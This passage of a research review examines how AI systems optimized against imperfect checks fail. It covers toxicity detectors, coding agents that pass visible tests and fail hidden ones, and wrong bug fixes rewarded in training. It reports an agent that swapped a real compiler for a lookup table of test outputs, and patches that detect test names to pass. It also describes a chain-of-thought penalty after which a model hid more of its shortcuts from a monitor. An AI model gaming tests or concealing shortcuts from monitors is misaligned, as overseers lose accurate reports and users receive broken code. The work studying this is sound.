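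Blocking words during generation is closer to the Instagram case. It does not change the model's weights, and blocked words reappeared in captions under other spellings for much the same reason that restricted tags did on Instagram.

### When avoiding harm is easier than hiding it

In an ablation in *Harder to Defend* (Kang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a model rewarded only for a low detector score wrote mostly harmless text, and people judged 9.6% of its outputs toxic. A bland or irrelevant answer easily gets a low score. Hiding an insult is harder, because the model has to keep the harmful meaning and also find wording that the detector accepts, and it earns no extra reward.

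A harmful answer should therefore be easier to avoid whenever a harmless one is available and nothing else in the task favours the harmful one. Most of the detoxification experiments met these conditions, because a sentence opening from the web can be continued in many acceptable ways.

Toxic output is harder to avoid when the context calls for something harmful. With RAD, Detoxify flagged at least one output for 2.2% of the non-toxic prompts that Coalson and colleagues used, but for 25.4% of the toxic ones. Because Detoxify mostly recognises explicit abuse, the gap shows this difficulty and is not evidence of disguised insults.

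Rewriting puts more pressure on a model to keep the harmful meaning, because it has to clean up a message while preserving what the writer meant. If the meaning itself is abusive, the model cannot fully do both. Replacing the offensive word gets the message past the word list but keeps the meaning, which is how the sexual demand survived in politer language. Training data may add to the problem. *Text Detoxification* (2025), which presents another rewriting model, attributes the model's poor handling of implied toxicity mainly to a lack of such examples in training. More examples could help the model recognise an implied insult, but developers would still have to decide when it should give up the writer's meaning.

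## Coding agents that pass the visible tests and fail the hidden ones

Software is easier to check than speech, because developers can run a program against a suite of tests that compare its behaviour with what they wanted. Developers increasingly let *coding agents* work against these suites. A coding agent is a language model that edits files, runs commands and revises its code with little supervision. It can write more code than anyone will read, so the tests are often the only check. When researchers keep a second suite hidden from the agent, its programs usually do much worse on that suite than on the visible one. Most of these failures look like residue, but a few experiments with a proper comparison found that working against the visible tests made something worse.

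### What a passing test covers

When a unit test passes, the program handles the input in that test. Programmers usually assume it handles similar inputs too, and for ordinary code they are mostly right.

It is riskier to assume that features work together because each works alone. In SQL, the standard language for querying databases, SELECT picks columns from a table, JOIN links the rows of two tables, GROUP BY collects rows that share a value, and HAVING keeps only the groups that meet a condition. Four tests can check a database's support for these features one at a time, but they cover none of the 11 ways to combine two or more of them.

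*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents visible tests of this kind. One agent's database passed all of them but only 35% of the hidden tests, which combined the features. The agent had written separate code for each feature, with no shared record of the available columns. When a hidden query joined employees with departments, grouped the result and filtered the groups, the GROUP BY code could not find the columns that the JOIN had added. Zhao and colleagues call this *feature isolation*, the most common failure they found.

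### How SpecBench works

SpecBench has 30 tasks, from a JSON parser (a program that reads a common data format) of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. For each task, the agent gets a written specification, starter code with unfinished functions, and the visible tests. The hidden tests are meant to add no requirements beyond the specification, and a reference program passes both suites. The measure is

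gap = visible pass rate − hidden pass rate

Zhao and colleagues tested three agents: Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, and OpenCode with several other models. Newer models have since replaced GPT-5.2-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6. An outer program called each agent repeatedly, using one of three search strategies. *Linear* always continues from the latest version of the code. *Autoresearch* also follows a single line of versions but keeps the one with the best score on the visible tests. *AIDE* builds a tree of versions and expands the most promising one. With *Autoresearch* and *AIDE*, the visible tests therefore influence the code both when the agent revises it and when the search chooses a version.

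### Where the gaps are largest

The agents passed nearly all the visible tests, so the gap between their visible and hidden scores depended almost entirely on how they did on the hidden tests. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks with a reference program under 10,000 lines, and 100 points on tasks with one over 25,000 lines.

| Lines in reference program | Tasks | Average lines | Visible tests | Hidden tests | Visible tests per 1,000 lines |
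|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10,000 | 9 | 5,100 | 53 | 102 | 10.4 |
| 10,000 to 25,000 | 13 | 13,800 | 66 | 80 | 4.8 |
| Over 25,000 | 8 | 45,600 | 54 | 99 | 1.2 |

The 90th-percentile gap, which only a tenth of runs exceed, grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in size (the paper's abstract gives 28). Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the number of possible interactions between parts of a program, which grows much faster than the number of features. A simpler cause may also contribute. The largest tasks had about as many visible tests as the smallest (last column), so the tests covered much less of each program. Size accounts for only about a fifth of the variation (R-squared 0.21), so it is a poor guide to any single run.

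Zhao and colleagues measured model strength by MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Stronger models had smaller gaps between their visible and hidden test scores, though none had a gap of zero. Strong and weak models had almost the same visible scores, so the difference in their gaps came almost entirely from the hidden tests.

No search strategy was best for every agent. Claude Code's gap between visible and hidden test results was 43 to 48 points with all three strategies. Codex passed the most hidden tests with AIDE and had its largest gap with Autoresearch, while OpenCode had its largest gap with AIDE.

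### The compiler that memorized its tests

One task was to write a C compiler, which translates C code into instructions a processor can run. In one run, Codex compiled the visible test programs with the compiler already on the machine and recorded their outputs. It then wrote a 2,900-line table that matched each program to its output. Its "compiler" looked up each input program in this table and produced code that printed the stored output. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

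Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. AIDE chose the table because its visible score was higher. The table's failure rate was 44 points lower than the compiler's on the visible tests and 43 points higher on the hidden ones. This is displacement through selection, although it is only one run. Zhao and colleagues sorted the agents' programs by type of failure and found that deliberate exploits like this one were rare.

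### Adding tests to the visible suite

If agents fail on combinations because the tests never show them any, adding such tests should help. Zhao and colleagues tried three visible suites and kept the hidden one fixed:

- the original suite, which tests one feature at a time
- the original suite with tests that combine features
- a fuller suite, whose combinations are about as difficult as those in the hidden tests

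The gap on the SQL database fell from 35 points to 9 with the second suite, but richer visible tests increased the gap on the C compiler by 25 points. The gap barely changed on several other tasks.

Zhao and colleagues think richer tests help when an agent can write the necessary code but has had no signal to do so, as with the SQL database. A compiler's parts depend heavily on each other, and the researchers suggest the agent struggled to satisfy a larger set of tests that made conflicting demands on the same code. The agent may also have had more reason to memorize answers, because a lookup table passes a difficult test as easily as a simple one.

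Both of these results are less certain than they look. The SQL task has only 11 hidden tests, so each is worth about nine points and the improvement amounts to roughly three tests. A gap can also shrink without the code improving, if harder visible tests lower the visible pass rate. On the compiler task, gaps in AIDE runs ranged from 0 to 99 points, so a comparison of a few runs could easily show a difference of 25 by chance. If the increase is real, the agents probably passed fewer hidden tests, since they already passed nearly all the visible ones and could not have gained much there. In that case, wider coverage made the remaining errors more common.

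### What the gap does and does not measure

Zhao and colleagues call their measure the "reward hacking gap", reasoning that a genuine solution would pass both suites. The reference programs show that such a solution exists, but not that a given agent could have written it. An agent that honestly tries to build a database but fails to make its parts work together has the same gap as one that cheats. *Countdown-Code* (2026), a study of reward hacking in programming tasks, distinguishes the two, counting a program as a hack only if it copies values from the visible tests or returns fixed answers.

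Weaker models show larger gaps between visible and hidden test scores, which suggests that inability explains much of the gap. Making each feature work alone takes less skill than designing a system in which the features work together. A weaker model can therefore match a stronger one on the visible tests and do worse on the hidden ones without being more inclined to cheat.

Zhao and colleagues also tested Claude's C Compiler, a 186,000-line program that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote under human supervision. Its developers had tested it with the GCC torture suite and had never optimized it against SpecBench. It still scored 14.5 points lower on the hidden tests (83.3%) than on the visible ones (97.8%). Nearly all the failures occurred because the torture suite checks that valid programs produce the right output, but not that a compiler rejects invalid ones. The compiler therefore accepted code that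 called a two-argument function with three arguments, or declared the same variable twice. The gap might have been larger if 150 of the 299 hidden tests had not come from the torture suite itself.

Without an earlier version for comparison, we cannot tell whether the compiler had become worse at rejecting invalid code. *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation* (2026) reports a simpler case, in which an agent was supposed to revise its programs whenever a visible test failed. All 55 of its first attempts passed the visible tests, so it revised nothing, and five of them failed the hidden tests. Those five errors are pure residue, because the agent made them before it received any feedback and the feedback led to no changes. Depending on the method, 5.6% to 18.8% of the study's programs that passed every visible test failed a hidden one.

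Some hidden-test failures come from the tests rather than from errors in the code. Ding (2026), in *What the Specification Did Not Say*, examined 98 tasks from the SWE-Milestone benchmark and found 25 with a test that depended on a name or file path the agent could not infer. Parts of the code with such a dependency failed in 80.6% of runs, compared with 48.4% for similar parts without one. Ding found almost no such tests in benchmarks whose tasks were screened or written to fit the tests. SpecBench's tasks were written along with their tests, so such dependencies probably explain only a small part of its gap.

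The hidden cases may also just be harder. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 recent models on 26 long engineering tasks. On the 21 tasks where both sets of cases could be scored, the models did 18 points better on the visible cases. Without two tasks whose visible data deliberately came from a different setting, the difference was 12 points. For the design of concrete buildings, Cole and colleagues also scored the best-known designs on both sets. The agents had a larger gap than these fixed designs, but about half of the excess was related to building size, which counted for more in the hidden set. The paper concludes that a raw gap is not evidence of overfitting.

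Cheating was also rare in OWE-Bench, where Cole and colleagues found it attempted in 38 of 2,912 runs (1.3%). Yet 134 of 896 attempts at software tasks (15%) passed every visible check and scored zero on the hidden cases. Gemini 4 Argon had by far the largest gap, at 35 points. On one task it rebuilt the example machine parts perfectly from drawings but missed details of similar parts that the examples did not include.

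Hidden tests are better at showing how far a visible score can be trusted than at identifying cheating. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave agents programming problems in an environment that made cheating easy. A language model judging the solutions detected clear cases of cheating very effectively, and hidden tests added very little.

### Comparing agents with and without the tests

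Every SpecBench agent could see the visible tests, so the benchmark cannot show how many hidden tests the same agents would have failed without that access. For example, an agent working from the specification alone might pass 40% of the visible tests and 35% of the hidden ones, while the same agent with access to the visible tests might pass 100% and 55%. The gap would grow from 5 points to 45, even though the agent's program would fail fewer tests of both kinds.

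In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) asked a coding agent to build other agents and varied the number of example cases it could see. They then scored those agents out of 100 on hidden cases. For an agent that translates scientific PDFs, the average score rose from 0 with no examples to 34.3 with two, and was 33.2 with four. For one that turns documents into slides, it rose from 4.2 to 33.5, then fell to 15.2. With only three runs per condition, that drop may be noise, but the gain from the first two examples is large on both tasks.

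Two other studies also found that visible tests help, though less directly. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), agents handled a series of requests for the same software. Their results improved by 4 to 5 points when they could see tests from earlier requests, partly because those tests revealed names and conventions that later tests relied on. In *NL2Repo-Bench* (2025), one agent's pass rate rose from 40.2% to 59.4% when it could see all the tests. That left no hidden tests, so the improvement may not extend to other inputs. The agent still failed about two fifths of the visible tests, which is further evidence that it lacked the ability to pass them.

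In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) compared coding agents with and without access to the tests, which SpecBench does not do, and found a new fault. They asked two agents to rebuild a data table for web pages as a library that other programmers could use in their own pages. A set of 222 tests operated the table through a demonstration page. The agents had no access to the tests in six runs. In 12 others, they could run the tests but saw only each test's name and whether it passed.

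Without the tests, the agents built real but incomplete libraries that passed between 148 and 189 tests. With the tests, 11 of the 12 runs produced libraries that passed 221 or 222. In the other run, the agent never ran the tests, and its library passed 161. Ma and colleagues then checked whether four main functions, such as sorting and selecting rows, ran from the library. In seven of the 12 runs with the tests, the agent had put at least one of these functions directly into the demonstration page. This did not happen in any of the six runs without the tests.

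To confirm this, they disabled the relevant library code and ran the tests again. One of the affected programs still passed all 29 column-resizing tests, while a program that did use its library failed 12 of them.

This is displacement, because a fault that the tests could not detect was more common in agents with the tests than in the same agents without them. The fault varied in severity. Of the 20 misplaced functions, 12 also existed in the library, where they might work if somebody used them, and eight were missing from it. Those eight came from three of the 12 runs with the tests, compared with none of the six runs without them, a difference that could easily be chance. The agents without the tests also built no demonstration page, so they had nowhere else to put the code. But their libraries were what the instructions asked for, and the instructions with the tests still required reusable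 parts.

In five tasks, Wang and colleagues had the coding agent improve an existing agent, which gave them a different kind of baseline. Scores rose by an average of 13.1 points on visible cases and 1.8 on hidden ones, so most of the improvement did not carry over, though hidden scores did not fall on average. On PinchBench, a set of tasks for agents, two coding agents added instructions for the visible types of task and used keywords to decide when to apply them. Their visible scores rose by 8.1 and 59.4 points, while their hidden scores fell by 15.2 and 15.1. Only one loss on PinchBench was statistically distinguishable from chance, so the evidence that errors moved to the hidden cases is suggestive, not firm.

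### Whether longer search makes it worse

Zhao and colleagues also measured the gap after each search step. The typical gap never disappeared, and for Codex and Claude Code it rose in later steps. The 90th-percentile gap often rose too. The typical gap stayed flatter with Autoresearch.

The SpecBench paper includes an earlier study by the same team, in which agents spent 100 steps trying to speed up small programs for graphics processors. The visible score was the speed of each program alone, and the hidden score was the speed of training a whole model with it. The gap between the share of tasks with a visible improvement and the share with a real one grew from 26.4 percentage points at step 10 to 57.8 at step 100.

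In both studies, the gap between visible and hidden scores grew with more pressure, which a single measurement at the end could not have shown. Lack of time is an unlikely explanation, since more steps did not close the gap. But the gap would also grow if visible scores rose while hidden scores stayed level, and that would be residue. To show displacement, the hidden scores would have to fall, as they did between the real compiler and the lookup table.

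Cole and colleagues ran six models on OWE-Bench with limits from 1/128 of the normal time to the full amount, and all six generally did better on the hidden cases when they had longer. The benefit eventually levelled off. On two tasks, giving finished runs another hour added only half a point on average, with a 95% interval from −1 to 2. Some programs' hidden scores fell during that hour, and in nearly nine out of ten of those cases the visible score stayed the same or rose.

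## Wrong bug fixes that tests accept and training rewards

Developers also train coding agents to fix bugs in existing software, and they usually reward a fix if it passes the tests. As in SpecBench, these tests check only part of what the code should do, so training can reward a wrong fix. In an audit of one agent's training data, about 7% of the fixes examined were judged wrong, although all of them had passed their tests. Nobody has measured whether training on the wrong fixes made such errors more common.

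### How a bug becomes a training task

On GitHub, where most open-source projects keep their code, a user describes a bug in an *issue*. A developer then proposes a *patch*, a set of edits that fixes it, in a *pull request*. The Qwen Team (2026), in *The Verification Horizon*, describes how a program turns a pull request into a training task:

1. It separates the developer's change into the fix and the tests that came with it.
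2. It restores the project to its state before the fix, inside a container that holds everything the software needs to run.
3. It confirms that the new tests fail on the old code and pass once the developer's fix is in place.
4. An agent receives the issue and the old code and writes its own patch. The reward depends on whether the tests pass.

Some developers instead use the tests to select training examples. They let an agent attempt many tasks, keep the attempts that pass, and train a model to imitate them.

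In *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks*, Masud, Wasi and colleagues (2026) recommend test results as the main reward for resolving issues, because success depends on whether the patch works. They also note that security and readability are hard to capture in a single reward.

Step 3 runs the tests on only two programs, the old code and the developer's fix. The tests may still accept a wrong fix, or reject a correct fix that differs from the developer's.

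The Qwen Team built a judge that inspects each task and removes those with unclear instructions or mismatched tests. Training on the remaining tasks gave better results on two benchmarks and similar results on a third. The filter targets both tests that accept wrong fixes and tests that reject correct ones, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

### Tests that reject correct fixes

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 such tasks from 12 Python projects. Software engineers had screened the tasks for unfair tests, but OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that many unfair tests remained. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. In at least 59.4% of these tasks, the tests rejected correct fixes.

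In 35.5% of the 138 tasks, the tests required details that the issue did not mention, such as a function's name, much as Ding found in SWE-Milestone. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for extra features. One issue described a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests came from a pull request that fixed three.

The 59.4% applies to hard tasks, and the share for the whole benchmark would probably be much lower. It still amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the 500. Yet *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) reports that the leading system had reached 97% by September 2026. Memory may explain part of this score. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that seemed almost impossible. In one, the model's written reasoning included a parameter, recalled from the project's release notes, that the tests required but the issue did not mention.

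OpenAI also looked for tests that check too little in a later audit of another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro (*Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*). Engineers named this as the most common problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% for a review led by AI agents. Both reviews covered only tasks that an automatic filter had flagged, so they may have missed other tasks with this problem. A more direct way to find such gaps is to write wrong fixes and see which ones pass.

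### Attacking the tests with wrong fixes

Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, did this for 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks:

1. A model acting as attacker reads the issue, the tests that a fix should make pass and the first 30 lines of the reference fix. It writes up to three patches that should pass the tests without solving the issue.
2. A program runs the patches that the attacker is fairly confident about in the task's container and keeps those that pass.
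3. It compares their text with the reference fix, ignoring spaces and comments, and discards any that match.
4. Another model writes a *probe*, a script that calls the changed code on 6 to 12 inputs and marks which of them the issue describes. The script runs twice with the reference fix, to exclude inputs whose results vary, and once with each remaining patch.

Rajan calls a task *hackable* if at least one passing patch behaves differently from the reference on a probed input. This comparison is needed because an attacker can accidentally write a correct fix. Claude Sonnet 4 found passing patches for 14 tasks, but for three of them the only passing patch it found was the reference fix. That left 11 hackable tasks, or 22.4%. With the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5, an average of 57.8% of tasks were hackable over three runs.

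| Attacker | Hackable tasks | Hackable on an input the issue describes |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Sonnet 5.5, without the reference excerpt | 32.0% | 10.2% |

Some of the patches cheated. One searched the call stack for the names of two test functions and applied the fix only inside those tests. But a patch that gives a different result is not always wrong, since the issue may not specify the behaviour. A person who read Sonnet 4's passing patches found genuine hacks in 16.3% of tasks. Nobody read the differing patches from Sonnet 5.5. The sample also comes from only two of the benchmark's 12 projects.

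The attackers had instructions to cheat, so these rates measure what the tests allow, not what agents normally do. Rajan examined both questions on DeepSWE, a newer benchmark. Attacks succeeded on nine of 112 tasks (8%). The audit confirmed 12 wrong patches among 1,344 passing patches by five leading models (0.9%).

The two figures are not fully comparable because the second excludes tasks that Rajan had already fixed. The second figure is also a lower bound, since a patch counted only if it broke a stated requirement when executed and was marked wrong in three model reviews. Another audit, TestJack, rejected 43.5% of passing attempts on DeepSWE, but it used different attempts and a different rule for confirming errors.

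### Wrong fixes in data that trained real agents

Rajan then applied the probes to the 5,016 trajectories used to train SWE-agent-LM-32B, an open coding agent. Each *trajectory* records an agent's work on one task. The developers created the tasks by inserting bugs into working code, and kept only trajectories whose final patch passed the tests.

Rajan could extract 3,973 patches, of which 280 matched the reference fix. The audit took one of the remaining patches per task in 12 projects and reached a result for 873. Of those 873 patches, 60.7% behaved differently from the reference fix on some input, and 19.4% did so on a case that the issue described.

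Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed the 169 patches in that 19.4% and judged 60 to be wrong fixes (6.9% of all 873), 91 harmless and 18 unclear. Many of the harmless differences were in ordering or formatting, and in 15 cases the agent's patch followed the issue more closely than the reference did. Claude Sonnet 5.5, without seeing those verdicts, agreed on 56 of the 60 and judged another 32 wrong. The estimated share of wrong fixes is therefore 6.4% if both reviews must agree and 10.5% if either is enough. No person labelled these patches, and models from one family wrote the probes and all the reviews, so they may make the same mistakes.

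The wrong fixes include some serious faults:

- A patch to a sign-in service removed two security checks from the part that issues access tokens. One check required an encrypted connection, and the other controlled which signature method a request could use.
- Another recognised the tests' random numbers and returned answers from a table that the agent had written.
- A third was supposed to load 589 components for highlighting code but loaded only 400.

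Two other training sets had somewhat lower rates. In R2E-Gym, 16.7% of 485 patches differed from the reference on a case the issue described, and the first review judged 5.4% to be wrong. One wrong fix made a website's cookie available to every subdomain even when the user had turned that off. In Open-SWE-Traces, a stricter review found nine wrong fixes among 384 patches (2.3%). Two of the nine came from tasks whose tests covered only unrelated work in the same pull request, so a patch could ignore the issue and still earn the full reward.

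These percentages are shares of accepted patches, not blind-spot rates, and they leave out patches that matched the reference.

### What agents may learn from these tasks

The audit shows how many wrong fixes the tests accepted and training could therefore reward, but it doesn't show that training made such fixes more common. Rajan makes no claim about the effect on training, and cites an experiment on simple programming problems in which leaky tests changed held-out results by only 0.20 points.

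Training on tests can also teach habits that prevent errors. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) compares an agent's work on the same tasks before and after reinforcement learning. The original agent tested its changes narrowly, while the trained agent first worked out what had to change and what had to keep working, then made its edits. However, these examples come from tasks that only the trained agent solved, so they were likely to show improvement.

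The Qwen Team observed a fault in how agents found their fixes, and it grew during training. Some agents searched the internet for the original pull request or copied its solution. The tests check only the finished code, so they cannot detect this. In a run without countermeasures, a growing share of successful attempts relied on these shortcuts, and success without them fell sharply late in training.

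In a second run, a monitor examined each trajectory and reduced the reward for suspicious behaviour. The table shows averages over three benchmarks.

| Training | Passed without a flagged shortcut | Passed with one | All passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the monitor | 40.2% | 28.6% | 68.8% |
| With the monitor | 60.5% | 0.6% | 61.1% |

The tests alone would have favoured the first model. This looks like displacement, although a copied fix may work well, so the fault lies in how the agent got the fix and in treating the score as a measure of its ability. The 0.6% may be too low, because the same monitor was used to train the second model and to measure it, and the model may have learned shortcuts that the monitor does not recognise. The Qwen Team tried to limit this by regularly reviewing new trajectories and adding any new shortcuts to the monitor's list.

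### Why the tests are hard to repair

The obvious way to catch a wrong fix that the existing tests accept is to add a test that fails on it and passes on the reference fix. Rajan had Claude Sonnet 4 write tests for hackable tasks and ran them on the reference fixes. Of the 105 tests that clearly passed or failed, 65 (61.9%) failed on the correct reference fix.

Some of these tests contained simple mistakes, such as importing code from the wrong place. Others reflected a misunderstanding of the software, such as one that required a function to decode text it is meant to encode. If developers added such a test to the reward, training would penalize correct fixes.

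A test that passes on the reference fix may also pass on the wrong one. Rajan used a language model to judge whether the remaining tests would reject the wrong fix, then ran them. Of the 42 positive verdicts that could be checked this way, 16 (38%) were wrong because the test passed on both patches. When Rajan relied on the model without first checking the tests against the reference, it classified seven of eight tasks as repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one.

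Repair works much better when both decisions are made by running the code. A later, larger search of SWE-agent-LM's training data found 324 wrong fixes, and Rajan obtained a working test for 290 of them. Each test is only guaranteed to block the wrong fix it was written for. SWE-bench Pro's maintainers spent 404 hours repairing or retiring 480 of its 731 tasks, but Rajan's attacks still succeeded on 23 of 100 tasks sampled from the new version. In one task, a security option was supposed to reject untrusted arguments, but the attacker's version rejected only the two that appeared in the tests.

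### Security of code that passes its tests

A patch can fix the reported bug and still be unsafe to use. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025) presents SusVibes, a benchmark that tests function and security separately. Its tasks come from features whose first version had a security flaw that somebody later corrected. The agent gets a description of the feature that does not mention the risk.

In *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback*, Le, Jang and colleagues (2026) ran several agents on the 186 tasks in SusVibes. One agent, OpenCode with GPT-5.4, met the functional standard on 93.0% of the tasks and the security standard on 28.5%. In Kadam's tests of current models, leading agents wrote working but insecure code on about four in ten tasks. SusVibes cannot show whether people would do better, because it includes only features that developers first got wrong.

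*How Safe Are AI-Generated Patches?* (Sajadi, Damevski and Chatterjee, 2025) provides a human baseline by comparing patches that models and developers wrote for the same issues. Three programs scanned the code for vulnerabilities, and a researcher inspected the findings if at least two programs flagged the same file. Across more than 20,000 issues, Llama 3.3 introduced 135 confirmed vulnerabilities and developers introduced 12. On a smaller set of 2,294 issues, the newer GPT-5.4 nano introduced three and developers introduced two.

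The difference for Llama is large, but it was under one vulnerability per 100 issues. SusVibes might suggest far more because all of its tasks involve security, while most bug reports do not. The counts also include patches that failed their tests and so would not have earned a reward.

Agents may overlook security because they take passing tests to mean the job is done. *SecureVibe* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compared a more secure agent with a less secure one on SusVibes tasks where both produced working code. The less secure agent was less than half as likely to plan and test for the hidden risk, and it stopped once the functional tests passed.

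Wang and colleagues then trained an agent on examples of secure coding, planning and testing. One version added reinforcement learning, with a reward of 0.5 for working but insecure code and 1 for code that passed both the functional and security tests. Their training methods improved security results by up to 6.9 points on BaxBench, a benchmark of web applications, and functional results by up to 13.6 points on SusVibes. Wider test coverage therefore did not have to make the code less functional. The result does not show whether training on functional tests alone makes code less secure.

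Adding a security checker helps only if the checker is reliable. Le and colleagues had GPT-5.4-mini revise programs over five rounds, each time with feedback from one of four checkers. They evaluated the results with hidden tests of function and security.

| Source of feedback | Change in programs it called secure | Change in programs that passed the hidden tests |
|---|---|---|
| FALCON | +33.3 points | +25.2 points |
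| CodeQL | +5.0 points | +6.7 points |
| A language model reading the code | +16.0 points | none |
| Attack tests written by a language model | +11.8 points | −1.7 points |

FALCON, the paper's own method, attacks the program and judges a record of what the program did. CodeQL scans code for known patterns. With the language model as judge, apparent security improved by 16 points while the hidden results stayed the same. This looks like residue that the judge no longer detected. The 1.7-point fall in the last row would count as displacement if it were reliable, but it is small enough to be chance.

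### Whether maintainers would accept the code

The people who maintain a project also care whether they can understand a patch and build on it later. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 patches by AI models without knowing who or what had written them. They also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already accepted, and approved 68% of them.

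That baseline matters because maintainers also reject some human patches that pass the tests. The models' approval rate was 34.9 percentage points below their test score before adjusting for the baseline, and 24.2 points below after. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the models' patches that pass the tests. Some of the rejected patches did not fix the bug or broke other code, while others were verbose or ignored the project's conventions.

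The models had one attempt each, whereas developers usually revise a patch after comments. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so current models may do better. Newer benchmarks have begun to cover these qualities. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes one that grades patches on hidden tests and on criteria written by maintainers.

METR also found weak evidence that test scores were rising faster than approval rates. This would mean that more patches were passing the tests but being rejected by maintainers, though not necessarily that the code was getting worse. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, approval barely changed, but many patches went from failing the tests to having only poor code quality. Those errors became less serious, but the tests could no longer detect them.

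According to Kadam, code that agents had repeatedly extended was 2.3 times as verbose as code in 473 human-written projects. Kadam reviewed 628 studies of ways to improve generated code, and only 70 measured any quality other than the one they targeted, so there is little evidence about whether optimization contributes to the verbosity.

In one of Kadam's experiments, a model revised its code in response to warnings from a program that checks code quality. Compared with choosing the best of several attempts at the same cost, revision was better only at reducing the warnings, and a language model judged the revised code to be worse for every model tested. Revision also lowered the share of correct programs on HumanEval+, an extended version of HumanEval, by up to 9.9 points compared with a single attempt. This drop did not appear on programming contests held after the models' training data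 ended, so it may be specific to HumanEval+, which the models had probably seen in training.

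## A penalty that reached a model's written reasoning but not its actions

The Qwen Team's monitor lowered the reward of coding agents that copied the original fix. Developers can also look for misconduct in a *reasoning model's* *chain of thought*, the intermediate text in which it works through a problem before it answers or runs a command. This text often shows that the model is about to take a *shortcut*, a reward hack such as writing code that recognises the tests. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), reading the reasoning can catch far more misbehaviour than watching actions and outputs alone.

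Penalizing a model whenever its reasoning mentions a shortcut covers only what the model writes, not whether it takes the shortcut. In October 2026, Google described a training run in which a penalty of this kind made the model write less about shortcuts, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became more common.

### How leaving out the mention can pay

Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, analyses the incentives of a model that earns reward for completing a task and loses some when an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a rule. In the simplest case, breaking the rule adds *g* to the reward, the monitor notices with probability *d*, and the penalty is *c*. Breaking the rule then pays on average if

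g > d × c

A model can respond to the penalty by giving up the violation, which forfeits *g*, or by making the violation harder to detect, which lowers *d*. Suppose a shortcut adds 0.5 to the reward and the penalty is 1. If the monitor detects 90% of the shortcuts that the reasoning mentions and 10% of the others, a mentioned shortcut changes the reward by −0.4 on average and an unmentioned one by +0.4. An honest attempt changes it by zero, so the unmentioned shortcut has the highest expected reward.

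This can happen without the model intending any deception, but training can favour unmentioned shortcuts only if the model already takes some. At the start of Google's run, the model didn't mention 11.2% of the shortcuts it took.

The result also depends on *g*. The detoxified models lost nothing by writing harmless text, but an honest attempt at a hard programming problem may fail, so the shortcut keeps its advantage.

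### What Google measured

Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe how a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. The detailed figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. The run was a small one and not part of any production model. Google reports three changes between the start and the end of training, each measured against a different base:

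- Terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent.
- The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.
- Features of the solutions that are associated with reward hacking became 26% more common.

The 61% is a fall in how often the terms appeared, not in the number of openly discussed shortcuts. If those shortcuts had also fallen by 61% while the unmentioned share rose to 36.4%, the total number of shortcuts would have had to fall by nearly half, which is hard to reconcile with the 26% rise in suspicious features. The terms may have become rarer partly because the model mentioned a shortcut once instead of several times, or stopped writing about shortcuts it considered and rejected.

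The 26% increase is the closest of the three figures to a count of shortcuts, though none of them is a direct count. It suggests that the total rose, although an honest solution can share some features with a hack. To combine the figures, suppose that the model initially took 200 shortcuts in 1,000 solutions, that shortcuts also rose by 26%, and that the model never mentioned a shortcut in an honest solution.

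| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts taken | 200 | 252 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 178 | 160 |
| Not mentioned | 22 | 92 |
| All solutions without a mention | 822 | 840 |
| Share of those that are shortcuts | 2.7% | 10.9% |

Shortcuts that the model mentioned in its written reasoning fell by only about 10%, while unmentioned ones became about four times as common. A developer who tracked only the mentions would have seen an improvement.

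The rise in unmentioned shortcuts does not depend on the 26% being accurate. Their share more than tripled, so their number rose unless the total fell by more than 69%, and nothing in Google's figures suggests so large a drop.

Google also looked at a comparable run with the model's thoughts hidden, and mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant throughout. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the fall in mentions, rather than something unrelated, such as the model growing used to the tasks.

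The cause of the 26% rise is less clear. Models often find more shortcuts as reinforcement learning continues, with or without a penalty on their reasoning. To find out whether the penalty contributed, we would need to compare the features of the solutions in both runs, not just the words in the reasoning. Several runs of each kind would also help, because two small runs can differ by chance.

OpenAI had found a similar effect in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, a March 2025 study of training against a monitor that reads a model's reasoning. OpenAI later summarized its earlier work in *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*, saying that rewarding reasoning for looking well behaved can lead a model to leave out incriminating thoughts when it misbehaves. OpenAI set out to study this kind of training, whereas Google came across the effect in an existing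 run.

### Whether the shortcuts moved

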